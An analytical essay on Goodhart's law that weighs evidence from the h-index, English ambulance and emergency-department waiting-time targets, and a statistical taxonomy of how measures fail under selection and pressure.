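People who cite Goodhart's law, in Hoskin's version or in Strathern's wording, usually mean at least one of three things: the measure has become less informative, people are gaming it, or whatever it was supposed to protect, such as teaching or health, has got worse. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others. The 2.1 can become less informative without any gaming, and a hospital could manipulate its figures while treating its patients better than before.

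### The h-index and scientific awards

A scientist has an h-index of 30 if they have 30 papers with at least 30 citations each, but not 31 papers with at least 31 each. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the index in 2005, and it now influences hiring, promotion and funding. It is a looser kind of target than a pass rate because nobody has to set a figure for scientists to reach, but they know that a higher index helps them.

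Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, took the 1,000 most cited researchers in each of four fields: biology, computer science, economics and physics. For each year they ranked them by h-index and again by number of major awards, such as Nobel Prizes and memberships of national academies. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. In physics, tau stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, then fell to 0.00 by 2019. Averaged over all four fields and two citation databases, it fell less, from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019. The h-index also became worse at predicting awards five years ahead.

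This is clearly a loss of information, but targeting may not have caused it. Koltun and Hafner connect the decline with changes in authorship. Among their physicists, the average number of coauthors per paper rose from 121 in 2004 to 952 in 2019, and each coauthor gets full credit for all of a paper's citations. When they divided each paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating the index, the resulting "h-frac" held up well, at 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019. Giant physics collaborations do not fully explain the decline, because the ordinary h-index still declined after Koltun and Hafner removed everyone who averaged more than 100 coauthors.

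Scientists may have added coauthors partly to raise their scores. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, warned in 1981 that giving every author full credit for a paper would let people create "false brownie points". But some projects, such as building a particle detector, need thousands of people whether or not anyone counts citations. H-frac may have stayed informative because it divides the credit, or because hardly any institution used it, so nobody was trying to raise it. We could find out which only if institutions started promoting people for their h-frac.

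Later criticism of the index does not help much with this question. *The H-index is an unreliable research metric for evaluating the publication impact* (Akhtar, 2024) compares the records of six scientists, five of them winners of major prizes. Six profiles can show that the index is misleading about particular people, but not that it has got worse.

### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

The English health service provides more direct evidence of gaming. From 1996 ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening ("category A") calls within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) reports that some services managed only 40 per cent in 1999–2000. From 2002–03 the target was a key part of the "star ratings" that the government published for each health organisation, and managers could lose their jobs over a poor rating.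 By the end of that year even the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent.

The Commission for Health Improvement, the inspectorate of the time, looked at the individual response times. If staff record times honestly, the number of calls should fall unevenly as the minutes pass, with no unusual change at eight minutes. In a third of services, the inspectors found evidence that someone had "corrected" times to bring them under eight minutes. Bevan and Hood print an example with a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implies that staff had reclassified calls that took between eight and nine.

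Services could also improve their figures without altering a recorded time. They decided which calls were category A, and the share they classed that way ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. The rules did not make clear when the clock started. Some services allegedly moved depots from the countryside to towns, which would get ambulances to more patients within the target time but leave rural patients waiting longer. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes how, years later, any vehicle could stop the clock, even a motorbike. One in four patients who needed hospital treatment then had a second, hidden wait for a vehicle that could carry them.

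People did game this target, but some of the improvement was probably real. Shaving up to a minute off recorded times could alone lift a service from 40 to 70 per cent only if 30 in every 100 responses had taken between eight and nine minutes. Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the gain was real, because nobody systematically audited the data. In the health service studies they reviewed, between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations had gamed a target. They concluded that the star ratings seemed to be pushing this share up, as honest managers learned that honesty put them at a disadvantage.

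For research that HEPI published in 2026, Shahenda Shehata, an accounting scholar at Heriot-Watt University, drew on 52 interviews at 18 British business schools, along with documents and social media. Shehata found that academics chose topics to suit journals and bargained over the criteria for promotion. Interviews can explain why people do this, which a graph of response times cannot, but they do not show how common it is or whether research or teaching is worse as a result.

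### Four hours in the emergency department

Another English target does allow a test of outcomes. From 2004 hospital emergency departments had to admit, transfer or discharge 98 per cent of patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the figure to 95 per cent in 2010. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) used data from all 155 hospital trusts, the organisations that run English public hospitals. They found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006. They looked for gaming and for neglect of work outside the target, and found no evidence of either.

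Bevan and Hood had found many reports of gaming. Hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period when their performance counted, and some kept patients in ambulances outside until they were sure of seeing them within four hours. Both findings could be right if such gaming was too rare to show up across 155 trusts. Patients can misremember how long they waited, but they had no target to meet, and their accounts suggest a real but smaller improvement than the official figures do. The share of patients who left within four hours rose from 77 per cent in 2002 to 96 per cent in 2004–05 in the official figures, and from 69 to 77 per cent in patient surveys over roughly the same period.

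A shorter wait does not necessarily mean better health. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits to English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013 and linked them to death records. Every hospital had the same target, so they could not compare hospitals with and without it. They used a method from tax research, in which economists look for people whose incomes bunch just below the level at which the tax rate rises. Emergency visits bunched just before the deadline, and were 2.5 times as likely to end in the last ten minutes before it as in any other ten-minute period, according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* (2018), a summary of an earlier version of the paper.

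Gruber and colleagues first estimated how long patients would have waited without the deadline. They fitted a smooth curve to the departures before three hours and after six hours and forty minutes, where they assumed the deadline made no difference, and continued it across the gap. Patients who stay longer are usually sicker, and the group leaving just before four hours included people who would have left later if staff had not hurried them through. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the death rate they would expect for this mix of patients without the target, and compared it with the actual rate.

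The target shortened waits by an average of 21 minutes for the patients it affected. Their deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 per cent, although the reduction had shrunk to about 3 per cent after a year. Doctors also admitted 12 per cent more of these patients to the wards, where the extra patients received no significant additional treatment. These admissions seem to have been made just to end the recorded wait, and they raised government payments to hospitals for inpatient care by about 5 per cent.

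Faster care, rather than the extra admissions, apparently saved lives. Deaths fell most for the most severe diagnoses, where waits were cut the most but admissions rose no more than for other diagnoses. When the wards were crowded, doctors admitted fewer extra patients, yet deaths fell about as much.

The estimate is reliable only if staff did not choose which patients to hurry for reasons related to survival. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories than those left waiting, which would make the estimated benefit too small. A more serious limit is that Gruber and colleagues estimated what would happen if the government removed the deadline but left the hospitals' staff and computers as they were. They did not compare hospitals before and after the government introduced the target.

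Other studies give partial support. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports research on more than five million English patients, which found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival. When NHS England planned to drop the four-hour target, Black (2022) used such evidence to argue for keeping it in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*. Australia introduced a similar rule, and Open Forum describes a study of 16 hospitals there that found less overcrowding but could not determine whether fewer patients died.

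A different waiting-time target did serious harm. Bevan and Hood report that one hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, at least 25 patients lost their sight as a result. The emergency department target benefited the patients whom staff hurried, whereas the eye clinic saw new patients sooner at the expense of existing ones.

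### What is left of "every"

A target can therefore be gamed and still do good. In the emergency departments, doctors admitted some patients needlessly to meet the deadline, but they also treated very sick people sooner, and on balance more patients survived.

This does not quite refute Hoskin, whose sentence is about the measure, not the patients. The four-hour figure did become less informative in some ways. A placeholder admission at three hours and fifty-five minutes counts as a success, just as a completed treatment does. But the recorded times seem to have stayed accurate. Gruber and colleagues checked the final digits of the times, which should be spread evenly from 0 to 9 if nobody is adjusting them, and concluded that staff had probably miscoded fewer than 1 per cent of records. It is also hard to say that the measure "became" bad, because it was a target almost from the start and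 there are no systematic records of waiting times from before the policy.

If "bad" means too misleading to be worth using, the four-hour figure is a reasonable counterexample to Hoskin's claim. The claim could be true of every measure if "bad" meant only "imperfect", but nearly every measure is already imperfect before it becomes a target.

Bevan later replaced the universal claim with conditions. According to LSE's summary of his research, targets backed by sanctions can work when they accurately measure something important and are hard to manipulate, but may fail when they measure only a proxy, as in policing. His examples of measures that work include ambulance response times, although staff in a third of services had apparently altered them, which suggests that a target can work despite a fair amount of gaming.

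### Is accountability to blame?

The four-hour target counts against Hoskin's claim that the law is the "inevitable corollary" of accountability. The failures people call Goodhart's law also occur where nobody is accountable in his sense.

Goodhart's banks are one such case, since they reacted to a change in controls without anyone grading them as persons. Some of Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants need no reaction at all. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post in which Garrabrant first set them out, describes one that follows from random error alone. Suppose that a candidate's examination score *S* is the sum of true quality *Q* and luck *N*. The two are independent, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. The expected quality of someone who scores *s* is then

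E[*Q* | *S* = *s*] = *s* × Var(*Q*) / (Var(*Q*) + Var(*N*)).

If quality and luck vary equally, this is *s*/2, so a score of 4 implies an expected quality of 2, with the other 2 expected to come from luck. A university that takes the top scores at face value will be disappointed, even if no candidate knew that it would use the score.

Selecting people by their scores also makes the scores less useful for telling those people apart. In this example, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 among all candidates but only 0.38 among the top tenth of scorers. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, uses the example of basketball, where height helps but the best few of the tallest players are unlikely to be the very tallest. Selection may also explain part of the decline in the h-index. Koltun and Hafner chose people who had many citations by about 2020, which would narrow the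 range of h-indices most in the final years of their data.

In this simple case the damage is easy to repair. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends "just use Bayes", which here means halving every score. This doesn't change the order of the candidates, so the top scorer is still the best bet. Other kinds of error can do much more damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if huge errors are rare but more common than comparably huge differences in quality, a higher score goes with lower quality among the very highest scores.

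*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that random error does not feel like what the original law was about, and that any definition that includes it is very broad. This seems right about Goodhart's law. Random error is also hard to reconcile with Hoskin's claim that a measure "becomes" bad when it is made a target, because the score was just as noisy before anyone selected on it.

Two of the other variants can also occur without anyone reacting. Extra height stops helping basketball players who are so tall that they have trouble running, and turning a barometer's needle to "fair" does not improve the weather.

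Hoskin's position is easiest to defend if he claims less. Luck and misleading correlations are as old as measurement, but they do little damage until someone selects people by a score or presses them to raise it. Accountability made such selection and pressure routine by giving everyone in an institution a number and a standard to meet. The ambulance figures fit this account. The eight-minute target had existed since 1996, but the big jump in the figures came after star ratings made managers answer for it. Waiting lists for planned hospital treatment also fit. In March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year, compared with 10 per cent of patients on the lists in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. Both cases are evidence that accountability makes people respond to a measure, but their response may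 be better work, gaming or both.

The usual remedies for gaming also suggest that Hoskin was right to stress standards set in advance. Manheim recommends keeping measures secret, varying them at random or choosing them afterwards. Bevan and Hood would publish the procedure beforehand and the details only later. People would still be accountable for their work, but they would not know exactly which number to raise. If this reduces gaming, advance notice is an important cause of gaming, and institutions can choose to give less notice. Shehata likewise concludes that "the problem is not accountability itself" but how institutions design and use it.

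Sidorkin (2015), in *Campbell's Law and the Ethics of Immensurability*, asks whether measures corrupt what they monitor "by necessity rather than by chance or by error". He thinks some of the damage is avoidable. When a test covers only part of the curriculum and schools have a lot at stake, teachers teach that part. The American National Assessment of Educational Progress avoids this by giving different questions to different pupils in a large sample. It can assess a whole state but not a single teacher, so no teacher has a reason to drill pupils for it.

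Sidorkin thinks other damage is unavoidable, because some relationships depend on people not measuring them. Three acquaintances do not add up to a close friend, and someone who starts counting has begun to treat friends as replaceable. He argues that schools are similar, because teachers have to get unpaid pupils to work, and both sides keep up the idea that the work is purely for the pupil's own future. Measurement threatens that idea, so people may behave worse even if nobody cheats. On this view, corruption would be inevitable in a school but not in a warehouse.

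He supports this mainly with analogies, and the evidence from emergency departments suggests that other things may improve even where he is right about the relationship. Gruber and colleagues quote a medical student who complained that staff knew patients by how long they had been in the department, and no longer by their names or conditions. This is close to the loss Sidorkin describes, but the target also appears to have reduced deaths among those patients.
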